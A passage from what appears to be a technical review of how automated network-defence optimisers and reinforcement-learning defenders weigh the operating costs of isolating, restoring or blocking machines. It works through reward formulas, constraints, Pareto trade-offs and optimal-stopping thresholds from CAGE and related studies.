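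It is also unclear whether the fees discouraged the defender from intervening. The equation for $A$ covers restoring and isolating but not waiting. If the defender has to do one or the other at every step, only the difference between the fees affects its choice. With both fees at 2, for example, every policy loses 2 per step, so the policies rank the same as with no fees. If the defender can wait without a fee, the same fees do discourage it from acting. The two probabilities can add up to less than 1, which suggests that waiting is possible, but Andrew and colleagues assume that the defender's only actions are restoring and isolating.

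Another problem is that, in the published list of equations fitted to the data, the isolation probability affects only the attack surface and the action cost, and the attack surface affects nothing else. If that list is complete, isolating a node incurs a fee but never reduces the number of compromises. Isolating nodes would then have no benefit beyond any saving on the restoration fee, so the experiment could not show whether pricing isolation limits its use. The list may be missing a link, though, because the exact equation for $H$ leaves out isolated nodes.

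### The cost of acting and the cost of searching

The total, $T$, measures the cost of a policy at a given step. The main results chart shows how close each optimiser had come to the lowest possible $T$, but its horizontal axis measures search cost. This is the cumulative cost of the trials, which Andrew and colleagues explain as effectively the number of times the optimiser had to probe the function.

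Suppose two optimisers each find a policy with a total cost of 12, the first after spending 10 units on trials and the second after spending 40. The first is the better optimiser, but the network is equally well off with either policy because their costs are the same.

In a simulator, a trial uses computing time and interrupts nobody. On a working network, trying out a policy that isolates the billing server would stop invoices during the trial. Search cost would then include some operating costs, but only those incurred during the search. If the defender adopted the policy afterwards, the interruptions would continue without adding to the search cost.

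Andrew and colleagues blur this distinction when they introduce the dynamic method. They write that it minimises the objective while accounting for the cost of intervention, and give the example of shutting down a node that runs valuable services. The loss of those services would continue for as long as the node stayed down, but the method's built-in cost setting covers only trials. In their model, the separate action cost, $A$, penalises the finished policy for its interventions.

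### Expected improvement per unit of cost

Causal Bayesian optimisation uses search cost to decide what to try next. For each candidate $x$, it calculates

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\max(y^{+} - y(x),\, 0)\right]}{\text{Co}(x)}$$

where $y^{+}$ is the lowest total found so far, $y(x)$ is the uncertain total that $x$ would produce, and $\text{Co}(x)$ is the cost of trying it. The top line is the expected improvement. A result worse than $y^{+}$ counts as zero rather than as a loss, because the optimiser can always go back to its earlier best. The optimiser tries the candidate with the highest ratio, updates its predictions and repeats the calculation.

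Suppose the objective counts only compromises, the lowest total so far is 20, and two options remain untested. Restoring machines more often is equally likely to give a total of 14 or 24. Disconnecting every machine is certain to give 0, but testing it costs ten times as much as testing the first option.

| Option | Possible totals | Expected improvement | Cost of trial | Improvement per unit of cost |
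|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore more often | 14 or 24 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Disconnect everything | 0 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

The optimiser tries restoring first. If the result is 14, repeating that trial offers no further improvement. Disconnection now offers an improvement of 14 at a cost of 10, or 1.4 per unit of cost, so the optimiser tries it next and gets a total of 0. It then returns disconnection as the policy with the lowest total. The high cost of trying disconnection delayed this choice by one round but did not affect the final comparison.

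Adding a price to the objective has a different effect. If disconnecting everything adds 30 to the total, its total rises from 0 to 30, which is worse than the existing best of 20. The expected improvement is then zero, so there is no reason to try it, however low the cost of the trial.

A tight search budget could also keep the optimiser from disconnecting everything. With a budget of 5 units, it could not test a full disconnection and would have to return the restoration policy. This protection would disappear if someone raised the budget or lowered the cost of the trials. In a simulator, testing a full disconnection may cost no more than testing anything else. If both trials cost 1, the optimiser tries disconnection first, because its ratio is 20, compared with 3 for the other trial.

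Aglietti and colleagues kept the two costs separate in 2020. Their objective contains only the expected value of the target, and they try to find its optimum while spending as little as possible on trials. One of their examples looks for the doses of aspirin and statins that minimise prostate-specific antigen, a blood protein used to check for prostate cancer. The best result came from no aspirin and the maximum allowed dose of statins. The objective did not include side effects or the price of the drugs, so neither could count against the maximum dose. Similarly, if a cyber defender's objective counts only compromises, the disruption caused by isolation cannot count against it.

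### How later work treats search cost

How researchers assign costs to trials can affect which optimiser looks best. In 2020, Aglietti and colleagues tested three schemes: a cost of 1 for each variable changed, a different fixed cost for each variable, and a cost that depended on the value chosen. Their main results use the first. In their simplest example, changing one variable is enough to reach the best outcome, but plain Bayesian optimisation always changes both, so each of its trials costs twice as much.

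Andrew and colleagues do not state how they charged for trials. If they also charged 1 per variable, plain Bayesian optimisation would have used 100 units over its 50 trials, because it sets both $P$ and $I$ every time. A causal method could have used from 50 to 100. Some of its lead on the results chart could then come from lower charges per trial rather than from needing fewer trials.

The published tests of the dynamic method also use a cost of 1 per variable. At each time step, the method makes a fixed number of exploratory trials and then carries out the best intervention it has found. Aglietti and colleagues assume that the trials leave the system's state unchanged. A simulator can easily meet this assumption by returning to an earlier state, but it would be much harder to meet on a working network, where isolating a server even briefly can interrupt jobs and alert the attacker.

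Gultchin, Aglietti and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Causal Bayesian Optimization*, extended the method to interventions that depend on circumstances, such as a statin dose based on a patient's age and weight. A network defender could use the same idea to isolate machines only when the risk is high. They measured the cost of interventions when evaluating their method, but it still minimises only the target.

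*Extending Multi-Source Bayesian Optimization With Causality Principles* (Jacobs and Javidian, 2026) uses a hypothetical medical study to show how much a more careful search can save. Researchers looking for the best treatment for heart disease can run trials at two hospitals, and each variable they change costs \$30,000 per hospital. There are five variables, but the causal diagram shows that changing three of them is enough.

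| Method | Variables changed | Hospitals used | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal optimisation, run separately in each hospital | 3 | 2 | \$180,000 |
| Optimisation that picks one hospital but ignores causes | 5 | 1 | \$150,000 |
| The two combined | 3 | 1 | \$90,000 |

A budget of \$400,000 would pay for four full rounds of the combined method but only two of either alternative. Jacobs and Javidian assume for this comparison that all three methods find equally good treatments. Their algorithm divides the expected gain from each source by its cost and stops once it has spent the budget. The budget covers only the search for a treatment and leaves out the cost of giving it to patients afterwards, which would matter to a health service.

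The most recent work still mostly uses simple search costs. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Huang, Le and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and benchmarks seven causal methods and plain Bayesian optimisation on 13 test problems, with limits of 20, 50 and 100 trials and 20 random starts for each. Every intervention cost 1, however many variables it changed, so dividing by cost had no effect. The benchmark shows how many trials each method needs, but it does not test how well the methods respond to differences in cost.

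The survey's results are also a reason for caution about the 2022 finding. No method was best throughout, and plain Bayesian optimisation remained competitive on several problems. With 100 trials on a three-variable chain, plain Bayesian optimisation scored 0.35 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for causal Bayesian optimisation and 0.95 for the dynamic version. On another small problem with only 20 trials, plain Bayesian optimisation scored 0.82, while the causal methods scored 0.14 and 0.51. Huang and colleagues treat the dynamic method's results as a stress test, because the method is meant for systems that change over time and these problems are static.

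Huang and colleagues ask future researchers to build explicit cost models into their benchmarks. They suggest that the cost of an intervention could depend on which variable it changes, how large the change is, and what safety and practical arrangements it needs. For a network defender, such a model could assign a higher cost to a trial on the billing server than to one on a spare laptop. This would favour trying the laptop first, but the optimiser would still choose its final policy by the objective alone.

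## Ways of making an objective count the cost of intervening

A designer can change an optimiser's final policy by adding operating costs to the objective, as a penalty either for each action or for the service that users lose. They can also leave the objective alone and limit the total disruption, or remove the most disruptive actions from the defender's options.

### A fee for each action

CAGE 2 charges a fee for restoring a machine. Kiely and colleagues give the reward at each step as

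$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - r - 10\,d$$

Here $h$ and $s$ are the numbers of hosts and servers that the attacker fully controls. $r$ is 1 if the defender restores a machine at that step, and $d$ is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server; each is otherwise 0. The formula subtracts 1 from $h$ because the attacker always keeps the user machine where it started. The best score is zero, which requires that the attacker gains full control of nothing else and the defender never restores a machine.

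At these prices, one restoration costs as much as ten steps of a compromised user machine or one step of a compromised server, and one disruption of the operational server costs as much as ten restorations. Suppose the attacker takes full control of a second user machine with eight steps left. Leaving it alone costs 0.8 and restoring it costs 1, so restoring it is worthwhile only if doing so also stops the attacker from spreading. If the attacker takes an enterprise server instead, leaving it alone costs 8, so the defender should restore it.

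The competition's results suggest that defenders respond to the fee. Kiely and colleagues tested the defenders against an attacker that takes no action, and almost all scored exactly zero, which means they never restored a machine. Without the fee, a defender that restored machines at every step would also have scored zero. But Kiely and colleagues report no run without the fee, so its effect on the defenders remains uncertain.

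Penalising one action encourages the defender to use others. In CAGE 2, analysing a machine, placing a decoy and removing an intruder who lacks full control all carry no penalty. The best defenders relied heavily on these actions. One mostly analysed machines and removed intruders, while two others placed many decoys. All three scored between about −11 and −14 over 100 steps against the B-line attacker. On a real network, decoys need maintenance and removing malicious software can interrupt legitimate work, so a defender trained with these penalties might do both too often.

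*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* notes that a valid restoration occasionally fails in this simulator, but the formula charges the defender for every attempt. The total also doesn't show what went wrong. A score of −12 could mean twelve restorations, or two restorations and one disruption of the operational server, outcomes that a factory manager would regard very differently.

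The penalties in the program may also differ from the published ones. *CybORG++* found that only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host. Other break-ins could therefore go unpenalised, while restoring the machine still lost the defender a point. A defender trained on that version would have had less reason to restore machines than under the published formula.

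### Charging for lost service

An objective can instead charge for what an action does to users. If $S_{i,t}$ is 1 when machine $i$ can serve its users at step $t$ and 0 when it cannot, and $v_i$ is the value of its service for one step, the charge is

$$\sum_i v_i\,(1 - S_{i,t})$$

Isolating an idle laptop then costs little, while isolating a busy file server costs a lot for as long as it stays offline.

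The causal model of CAGE 2 in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* appears to have this design. Its reward contains separate terms for intervention, service and intrusion:

$$R_t = -q_t - \sum_i \psi_i\,(1 - S_{i,t}) - \sum_i \beta_i(I_{i,t})$$

The fee $q_t$ is 1 for a restoration and 0 for anything else. The penalty for losing a service, $\psi_i$, is 10 in the operational zone and 0 in the other zones. The intrusion charge $\beta_i$ depends on the attacker's access, $I_{i,t}$. For each machine under the attacker's full control, the charge is 0.1 in the user zone and 1 elsewhere.

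However, only the attacker can set $S_{i,t}$ to 0 in this model. The paper describes restoration as temporarily disrupting a machine's service, but its equations leave the service running. The defender therefore loses the same one point for restoring any machine, as in the original reward. If the model counted the operational server as offline for three steps during restoration, the penalty for lost service would be 30 points. Tolerating an intruder on that server for a while, at 1 point per step, could then be better if the risk of disruption was low.

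The equations also have no way to restore a service after the attacker has stopped it. Taken literally, they would deduct about 500 points for one disruption halfway through a 100-step episode, compared with 10 in the formula from Kiely and colleagues. The published scores are close to those from the competition, so the experiments probably used the simulator's own reward.

Those experiments compared methods of finding a policy, using the same penalties for intervening in each. Against the B-line attacker over 100 steps, a tree search that took 30 seconds per decision scored −13.3 on average, and a PPO defender trained for 2,000 minutes scored −13.7. When the researchers rearranged the user and enterprise zones, the tree search still scored −13.3, but the PPO defender scored −429. Training with suitable penalties does not ensure that a defender will make sensible trade-offs on a network with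 a different layout.

The paper also proves that a defender cannot work out from logs alone how its interventions affect the objective. The proof uses one objective that depends only on intrusions and another that depends only on service. Both are consistent with the same logs, but cleaning a machine affects them differently. More log data would therefore not show how much the service is worth, so the designer has to supply that value.

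### Simulated users who cannot do their work

*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAGE 4, which puts a team of defenders in charge of an enterprise network. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes CAGE 4's simulated users, who can use every system in the network. The defenders lose points when these users cannot use the resources they need. Under such a rule, defenders lose no points for cutting off a server that nobody needs at that moment, but they lose points for disconnecting the whole network because that stops everyone's work.

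The users also create a risk, because there is a small chance that one of them falls for a phishing message and gives the attacker access to a random machine. An objective that counted only compromises would therefore favour stopping their work altogether. Penalising failed work offsets this incentive.

CAGE 4 has a planning phase and two missions, with different rules about which zones may communicate. Some operational zones become isolated during the missions, so blocking the same connection can follow the rules in one phase and stop legitimate work in another. A penalty for users' failures can reflect that change without a separate penalty for every action in every phase, provided that the simulated users also change what they try to do.

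The objective still leaves out any work the simulated users never attempt, such as an overnight backup. The penalty can also come several steps after the action that caused it, when someone first tries to use the missing service, so it is harder for the defender to learn which action was responsible.

### Availability ratings on a cyber range

Nyberg and colleagues used ratings instead of observing whether users could work. An outside party, who had also designed the network's functions, supplied each machine's ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. As a formula, the cost at each step is

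$$\sum_{x \in K} (C_x + I_x) + \sum_{x \in D} A_x + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x \in B} A_x$$

where $K$, $D$ and $B$ are the sets of compromised, shut-down and blocked machines, and $C_x$, $I_x$ and $A_x$ are the three ratings for machine $x$.

Suppose a machine has ratings of 3, 3 and 4. A compromise costs 6 per step, shutting the machine down costs 4, and blocking its traffic costs 2. If these costs last equally long and the action is certain to prevent the compromise, shutting the machine down is worthwhile when the risk of compromise exceeds 67%, and blocking its traffic is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 33%. Blocking does not stop attacks from inside the same subnet, so its threshold is higher in practice. A machine with ratings of 1, 1 and 5 would cost 2 per step if compromised and 5 if shut down, so shutting it down can be worthwhile only if this also protects other machines.

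The charge for a shutdown is the same whether or not anyone is using the machine. Nyberg and colleagues ran some tests without simulated office workers, and the defenders still incurred the full availability costs. The formula also adds up a separate charge for each machine. If shutting down a server prevents people on five other machines from working, the charge covers only the server, unless the server's rating already accounts for the other five.

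Even when the objective penalises lost service, a defender that misreads the evidence can cause a lot of disruption. Against the guided attacker, the defender trained with false alarms had average availability penalties of 1,541 points without office workers and 4,157 with them, while its attack penalties hardly changed, at 1,673 and 1,655. The workers raised the chance of a false alert from 1.7% to 3.3% per step for each type of attack activity on each part of the network, and the defender responded by shutting down or blocking more machines.

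On these averages, this defender would be worth using only if attacks counted for more. With office workers present, it reduced attack costs by 1,228 points compared with doing nothing but lost 4,157 points of availability, so each attack point would have to count about 3.4 times as much to make up for the loss. Without the workers, each would have to count only 1.25 times as much. Nyberg and colleagues estimate that attack costs would have to rise by roughly 30%, which is close to the 25% increase needed without workers but far below the increase of about 240% needed with them.

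### A penalty for isolating a clean machine

An objective can make the penalty for isolating a machine depend on whether the isolation was a mistake. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, used this design on simulated networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. One controller, the planner, picks a subnet every five steps. Another, the executor, acts within that subnet at every step by placing a decoy, isolating a machine or doing nothing.

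The defender loses 1 point immediately for isolating a machine and 0.1 points at each step afterwards. If the machine was clean, the defender loses another 10 points. It also loses points when the attacker succeeds, from 1 for a simple scan of the network to 50 for disrupting the target server. It gains 10 to 25 points for successes such as catching the attacker or protecting a critical machine.

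The defender cannot be sure which machines are clean, so it has to consider the expected loss from isolating one. If it believes there is a 64% chance that the attacker controls a server, isolating that server has an expected initial loss of $1 + 0.36 \times 10 = 4.6$ points. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is 10 points. The loss falls as the evidence of an intrusion grows, so the defender gains from investigating before it acts.

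However, the penalty measures mistaken isolation, which can be quite different from lost service. The billing server can still send invoices after an attacker has entered it, but the penalty for isolating it would be only 1 point at first, compared with 11 for a spare clean laptop.

Doppalapudi and colleagues also cap the recurring charges for isolation and decoys at 1.5 points per step. Isolating fifteen machines, which is every machine on the smallest network, reaches the cap. On the largest network, the defender could isolate dozens more with no further recurring charge, although each would still incur the initial charge.

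The bonuses create another problem, because the defender earns 15 points for diverting the attacker into a decoy but none when nobody attacks. If the attacker keeps falling for decoys, letting it continue could score better than shutting it out completely. A penalty for lost service would not correct this, because the attack might not disrupt service for anyone.

In the study by Doppalapudi and colleagues, the language model Llama-3.3-70B made both kinds of decision without any training for the task. On the largest network, the attacker facing this model took over a new machine in 1% of steps and never disrupted its target. Against controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the attacker took over a new machine in about 18% of steps and caused disruption in 15%. Each result comes from 20 episodes of 100 steps, all with the same random seed.

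The three published measures cover how often the attacker takes over a new machine, disrupts its target, or fails. None counts the clean machines that the defender isolated, and the comparison omits total rewards. The language model may have kept the attacker out with a few well-chosen isolations or with many unnecessary ones, and on the 15-machine network it had enough steps to isolate every machine. The trained controllers had learned from an objective that penalised disruption, so a comparison based only on attacks could favour a controller that gives less weight to those penalties. Including operating costs in the objective helps little in judging a defender if the published results omit them.

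### Limits and shadow prices

An organisation may find it easier to say how much disruption it can tolerate than to put a price on each interruption. A constrained Markov decision process expresses this as

$$\text{minimise } C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le d$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the expected loss from attacks under policy $\pi$, $D(\pi)$ is the expected disruption and $d$ is the limit. A standard way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a price, using a formula called the Lagrangian:

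$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = C(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(D(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier, $\lambda$, is the price of one unit of disruption. For any fixed value of $\lambda$, the part $-\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the optimiser is solving an ordinary problem with a price. After each round, the program adjusts that price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(D(\pi) - d)\big)$$

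The step size, $\eta$, controls how quickly the price changes. Too much disruption raises the price, and too little lowers it.

In the earlier example with ten machines, a limit of two isolations selects the same machines as any price between 2 and 30. If the price starts at zero, the optimiser isolates all ten, eight over the limit. With a step size of 0.5, the price rises to 4. The optimiser then isolates only the two riskiest machines, which meets the limit exactly, so the price stops changing.

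The multiplier is also called the shadow price, because it measures how much the objective would improve if the limit were one unit looser. In the example, raising the limit from one isolation to two reduces the expected loss by 30, but raising it from two to three reduces the loss by only 2. Each isolation has an operating cost of 5, so it is worth raising the limit to two but not to three.

The basic formula limits expected disruption, so actual disruption can vary around the average. With a limit of 1.5 isolations, the best policy isolates one of the two risky machines every time and the second one half the time. A fixed price cannot enforce that split, because the optimiser isolates both machines at any price below 30 and neither at any price above it. At exactly 30, all the choices score the same. An average limit of two isolations a day would also allow the defender to disconnect all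 ten machines on one day in five. To rule that out, the organisation has to apply the limit at every step.

Kunz and colleagues required the defender in their cyber-defence experiments to keep 60% of the network available, but did not penalise disruption within that limit. If every node counted equally, the defender could put even the four most useful of the ten nodes out of action without penalty. A limit alone prevents extreme disruption, but the defender has no reason to avoid smaller amounts unless each interruption also carries a penalty.

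### Comparing trade-offs on a Pareto front

A designer can also wait to choose a price or a limit until the available trade-offs are clear. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The results of these policies form the Pareto front. Along the front, attack losses can be reduced only by losing more service, and vice versa.

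*Multi-Objective Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Bhatija, Zuercher and colleagues, 2025) extends causal Bayesian optimisation to problems with several objectives. One example returns to the statin problem, in which minimising prostate-specific antigen alone had led to the maximum dose. For patients who are sensitive to statins, the paper minimises both the antigen and statin use, which gives a range of options from which a doctor and patient could choose. In network defence, lost service could likewise be a second quantity to minimise.

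The results from Nyberg and colleagues' cyber range illustrate such a choice. With office workers present, any automated defender with lower attack costs than another had higher availability costs, so the best choice depends on how much a point of attack cost matters compared with a point of availability cost. Nyberg and colleagues weighted the two equally in the total. The ranges below follow from their average costs.

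| Best automated defender | Weight of an attack point: exploratory attacker | Weight of an attack point: guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Below 0.7 | Below 3.4 |
| Trained with false alarms | 0.7 to 4.6 | 3.4 to 22 |
| Acts on every alert | 4.6 to 10 | 22 to 85 |
| Trained without false alarms | Above 10 | Above 85 |

The higher thresholds are very uncertain because they depend on small differences in average attack costs. Against the guided attacker, for example, the averages for the last two defenders differ by only 44 points, while their runs vary by several hundred.

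When the people who did the same task are included, the only Pareto-optimal choices against the exploratory attacker are using people and doing nothing, because people had lower attack and availability costs than every automated defender that acted. Only two people faced this attacker, so their advantage is also uncertain. The comparison still illustrates a limit of pricing. A new price can only select a different trade-off among the available policies, whereas a defender that is better at recognising false alarms can reduce both costs.

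A price can also miss some Pareto-optimal policies. Suppose three policies produce these results:

| Policy | Attack loss | Lost service |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 |
| Permissive | 10 | 0 |

None of the three policies is worse than another on both attack loss and lost service. At a price of 1 per unit of lost service, the cautious, balanced and permissive policies have total losses of 10, 12 and 10. A lower price favours the cautious policy and a higher one favours the permissive policy, so no price selects the balanced one. A limit of 6 on lost service selects it if the optimiser has to choose a single policy. If the optimiser can alternate, it can use the cautious policy 40% of the time and the permissive one the rest, which matches the balanced policy's attack loss of 6 on average and reduces the average service loss from 6 to 4. Whether that is acceptable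 depends on whether users can tolerate occasional large interruptions.

### Taking actions away from the defender

A designer can prevent some kinds of disruption regardless of the objective. CAGE 2 has no isolation action, and Andrew and colleagues reconnected isolated nodes automatically after five steps. Nyberg and colleagues exempted the monitoring subnet from the defenders' actions, so the defenders could not shut down the systems that recorded the experiment.

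These restrictions do not require anyone to estimate the value of a service, and they still work if the defender has learned badly. But they rule out disruptive actions even when they would be worthwhile. If an attacker is about to spread from an exempt file server to every other machine, the defender cannot isolate the server, even if a short interruption would prevent much greater damage.

An attacker can also use an exempt machine as a safe base. In Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, the attacker started on a machine that the defenders could neither see nor control, so they could never remove the attacker from the network, and its scans of other machines kept setting off alerts. The defenders could respond only by restricting the machines it might attack, which incurred availability costs.

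Disruption can cost more when the defenders have no action that repairs it. The defenders acted through Wazuh, a security monitoring system whose "Active Response" feature runs prepared commands on machines. They had one command to shut a machine down and another to block its traffic, but none to reverse either. With a charge every 30 seconds, wrongly shutting down a machine with an availability rating of 5 ten minutes into the two-hour run would cost 1,100 points by the end. That is slightly more than the people's average availability cost over the whole run against the exploratory attacker. Automatic reconnection would limit the damage from such a mistake, but it would also give the attacker another chance if the alarm had been correct.

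### When the designs lead to the same policy

The four designs are equivalent when they make the same machines worth isolating. A fee matches a charge for lost service if every isolation interrupts work of equal value. A limit matches a fee if the fee lies within the range of shadow prices at that limit. A restricted action set matches both if the only machines the defender can isolate are the ones it should.

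Small changes to the ten-machine example show how these designs can give different results. In the table, the limit allows two isolations, and the restricted defender can isolate only the two machines that are normally at high risk. Both objectives count only compromises. Each entry gives the number of machines isolated, followed by the expected total of attack losses and operating costs.

| Situation | Fee of 5 | Charge for lost service | Limit of two | Eight exempt machines |
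|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two machines at 30% risk, eight at 2% | 2; total 26 | 2; total 26 | 2; total 26 | 2; total 26 |
| All ten at 2% | 0; total 20 | 0; total 20 | 2; total 26 | 2; total 26 |
| All ten at 20% | 10; total 50 | 10; total 50 | 2; total 170 | 2; total 170 |
| As in the first row, but isolating one risky machine costs 50 | 2; total 71 | 1; total 51 | 2; total 71 | 2; total 71 |

When every risk is low, the limit and the exemptions still let the defender isolate two machines, which it does because the objective assigns those isolations no cost. When every risk is high, both designs prevent it from isolating the other eight. With the fee, the defender adjusts to both changes in risk. The fee fails in the last row because it stays at 5 when the real operating cost of isolating one machine rises to 50. Only the charge for lost service reflects that difference, and only if the designer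 has valued the service correctly.

A limit on isolations can also protect against errors in the evidence. Suppose a faulty detector reports a 20% risk for every machine when the real risks are those in the first row. A defender charged a fee of 5 per isolation would isolate all ten machines, at an operating cost of 50. Adding a limit of four isolations would cut that to 20. But if the risks really were 20%, the limit would leave six machines exposed and raise the expected total from 50 to 140. The right limit therefore depends partly on how often the detector is wrong.

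## How duration and timing change the price

In the ten-machine example, the defender decides once, so it doesn't matter whether a price of 5 covers a minute or a day. On a working network, an isolated machine stays offline until someone reconnects it, and the defender can act now or wait for more evidence. The same price can then be far too low or have no effect on the policy.

### One charge, or a charge for every step

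In a simple example, an attacker has probability $p$ of compromising a connected machine at each of 25 steps. Each compromise causes a loss of 100, and staff repair the machine at once, so the attacker can compromise it again at the next step. Leaving the machine connected has an expected loss of $25 \times 100 \times p = 2{,}500p$. Isolating it for the whole period prevents that loss.

If the objective charges 5 for every step of isolation, the total charge is 125, and isolation is worthwhile when $p$ is above 5%, the same threshold as for a single decision. If the objective charges 5 once for the whole period, isolation is worthwhile when $2{,}500p > 5$, that is, when $p$ is above 0.2%. The gap between the two thresholds widens as the isolation gets longer.

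| Steps isolated | Threshold at 5 per step | Threshold at 5 once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 25 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 250 | 5% | 0.02% |

The entry "isolate a machine: 5" could mean a single charge or a charge for every step. Suppose the real operating cost is 5 per step and the risk is 1%. Isolating the machine for 25 steps prevents an expected loss of 25 but costs its users 125. Under a single charge, isolation appears to gain 20, but it actually loses 100. Isolation is free after the first step, so the defender has no reason to reconnect the machine while any risk remains. Automatic reconnection reduces the problem because the defender is charged again each time it isolates the machine. Under the five-step rule that Andrew and colleagues used, it would be charged five times in 25 steps, and the risk threshold for isolation would be 1%.

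With a fixed charge per step, the total charge for an outage also depends on how long each step lasts. At 5 per step, the charge for an hour offline is 600 if each step lasts 30 seconds, but 60 if each lasts five minutes. Hicks and colleagues add that real defensive actions can take seconds, minutes or longer, and can overlap, whereas the usual method treats every step as equally long. Charging for each minute of lost service avoids both problems.

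### Waiting for more evidence

Waiting gives an intruder more time, but it keeps the service running and may bring another alert. In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler treat this choice as an optimal stopping problem, in which a decision-maker watches a process and chooses when to act. At each 30-second step, the defender either continues or blocks the network's gateway, which ends the episode. An intrusion has a 20% chance of starting at each step. The defender uses the alerts and login attempts so far to estimate the probability that an intrusion is under way, and acts on that estimate.

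The rewards at each step are as follows.

| Action | No intrusion | Intrusion under way |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +10 | −90 |
| Block the gateway | −100 | +100 |

The −90 combines 10 points for serving clients with a loss of 100 from the intrusion.

The best policy is to block once the belief $b$ reaches a threshold. The expected reward for blocking now is $200b - 100$, which is a straight line in $b$. The best expected reward for continuing is a convex curve, because an unsure defender can still learn more and adapt. A straight line can be at or above a convex curve only on a single interval. That interval includes $b = 1$, where blocking is best, so it runs from some threshold up to 1.

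Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, extend the model to several interventions in a fixed order. The defender first revokes user certificates, then drops traffic from suspicious addresses, and finally blocks the gateway, which is the most disruptive action. They prove that the defender must be at least as confident of an intrusion for each action as for the one before it, provided that more alerts are stronger evidence of one.

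This ordering arises because blocking the gateway ends the episode, and with it all later rewards for service. Every intervention loses the same one point for service at the step when it is used. In this version, an intrusion has a 1% chance of starting at each step, so a defender that uses all its interventions at the start gives up about 100 points of service on average.

### What the stopping experiments found

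For both studies, Hammar and Stadler measured alerts on an emulated network of 31 components and used the measurements to train defenders in simulation. In the version with one intervention, the trained defenders scored close to an ideal defender that knew when the intrusion began. Always blocking at the sixth step was too early in 50% of episodes, and blocking at the first alert was too early in 80%. The trained defenders usually blocked once the total alert count passed about 130. They used this count as a substitute for the belief, which they never calculated.

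In the version with several interventions, Hammar and Stadler also tested the trained defenders on the emulated network. The defenders prevented almost every intrusion and rarely intervened too early. They did much better than a defender that intervened at every alert, and better than Snort, an intrusion detection program, set to drop suspicious traffic. Early interventions were more common against attackers that set off fewer alerts. Each evaluation used 500 simulated episodes but only five on the emulated network, so there is less evidence from the more realistic setting.

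The attackers followed fixed scripts, although *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) proves that thresholds also describe the best strategies against an attacker that adapts. Each study with scripted attackers used one set of rewards, so the experiments show that a defender can learn a good threshold for given prices, but not how the threshold changes with those prices.

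### When a higher price moves the threshold

The model with one intervention allows a rough calculation. Compare blocking now with waiting one more step and then blocking. Let $v$ be the value of one step of service and $e$ the penalty for blocking too early. Waiting gains $v$ but loses 100 if an intrusion is under way. If none is, there is a 20% chance that one starts in the meantime, which changes the result of blocking from $-e$ to +100. Blocking now is therefore better when

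$$100b > v + 0.2\,(1 - b)(100 + e).$$

With the original rewards, this requires a belief above 36%. The real threshold is at least that high, because waiting can also bring new evidence. The table shows how different price increases change the result.

| Change to the rewards | Belief needed |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| A fee of 500 for every block, justified or not | 36% |
| A penalty of 500 for blocking too early, instead of 100 | 59% |
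| Service worth 50 per step, instead of 10 | 64% |
| A fee of 500 for every block, with a discount factor of 0.9 | 68% |

Without discounting, a fixed fee of 500 does not change the best policy. An intrusion is certain to start eventually in this model, and letting it continue forever costs more than any fee. Every sensible policy therefore blocks the gateway, and pays the fee, exactly once. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, proves the corresponding result for several interventions, that the best policy carries them all out in finite time. Waiting avoids the fee at the current step but only postpones it. Discounting makes postponement worthwhile because a later fee counts for less.

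On a real network, a mistaken block usually causes an extra outage. Staff reopen the gateway, and the defender may have to block it again when an intrusion does occur. The penalty for blocking too early should account for that extra outage. At 10 points per step, a penalty of 500 represents 50 steps of lost service, or 25 minutes.

If each step of service were worth more than the 100 points deducted for an intrusion, the defender would do better to keep the gateway open throughout the attack. Hammar rules this out by assuming that a step of intrusion always loses the defender more points than a step of service earns. This seems reasonable when an attacker is stealing payroll records, but less so for a minor intrusion on a hospital system that staff need at that moment.

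### Recovery and actions that cannot be undone

Service may not return as soon as a machine reconnects. Staff may have to restart jobs, check data and let users back in. Suppose this takes ten steps, at an operating cost of 5 per step. Isolating the machine for $d$ steps then costs $5(d + 10)$ and prevents an expected loss of $100pd$, so the threshold is

$$p > 5\% \times \left(1 + \frac{10}{d}\right).$$

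The threshold is 55% for an isolation of one step, 15% for five steps and 7% for 25. Recovery should be priced as a single charge, added to the charge for each step offline. Charging only per step would greatly understate the cost of repeated short isolations.

Because of recovery, the defender also needs strong evidence to begin a short isolation but much weaker evidence to continue one. Once a machine is offline, it will need ten steps of recovery no matter when it reconnects. Delaying reconnection by one step costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of $100p$, so it is worthwhile whenever the risk $p$ is above 5%.

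Spare capacity can make recovery less disruptive. Hammar and Stadler's *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) studies a service with copies running on several nodes. A controller on each node decides when to recover it, and another sets the number of copies. The paper measures both the average time from a compromise to the start of recovery and the fraction of time spent on recovery. Both measures are needed because a defender could minimise the delay by recovering nodes constantly.

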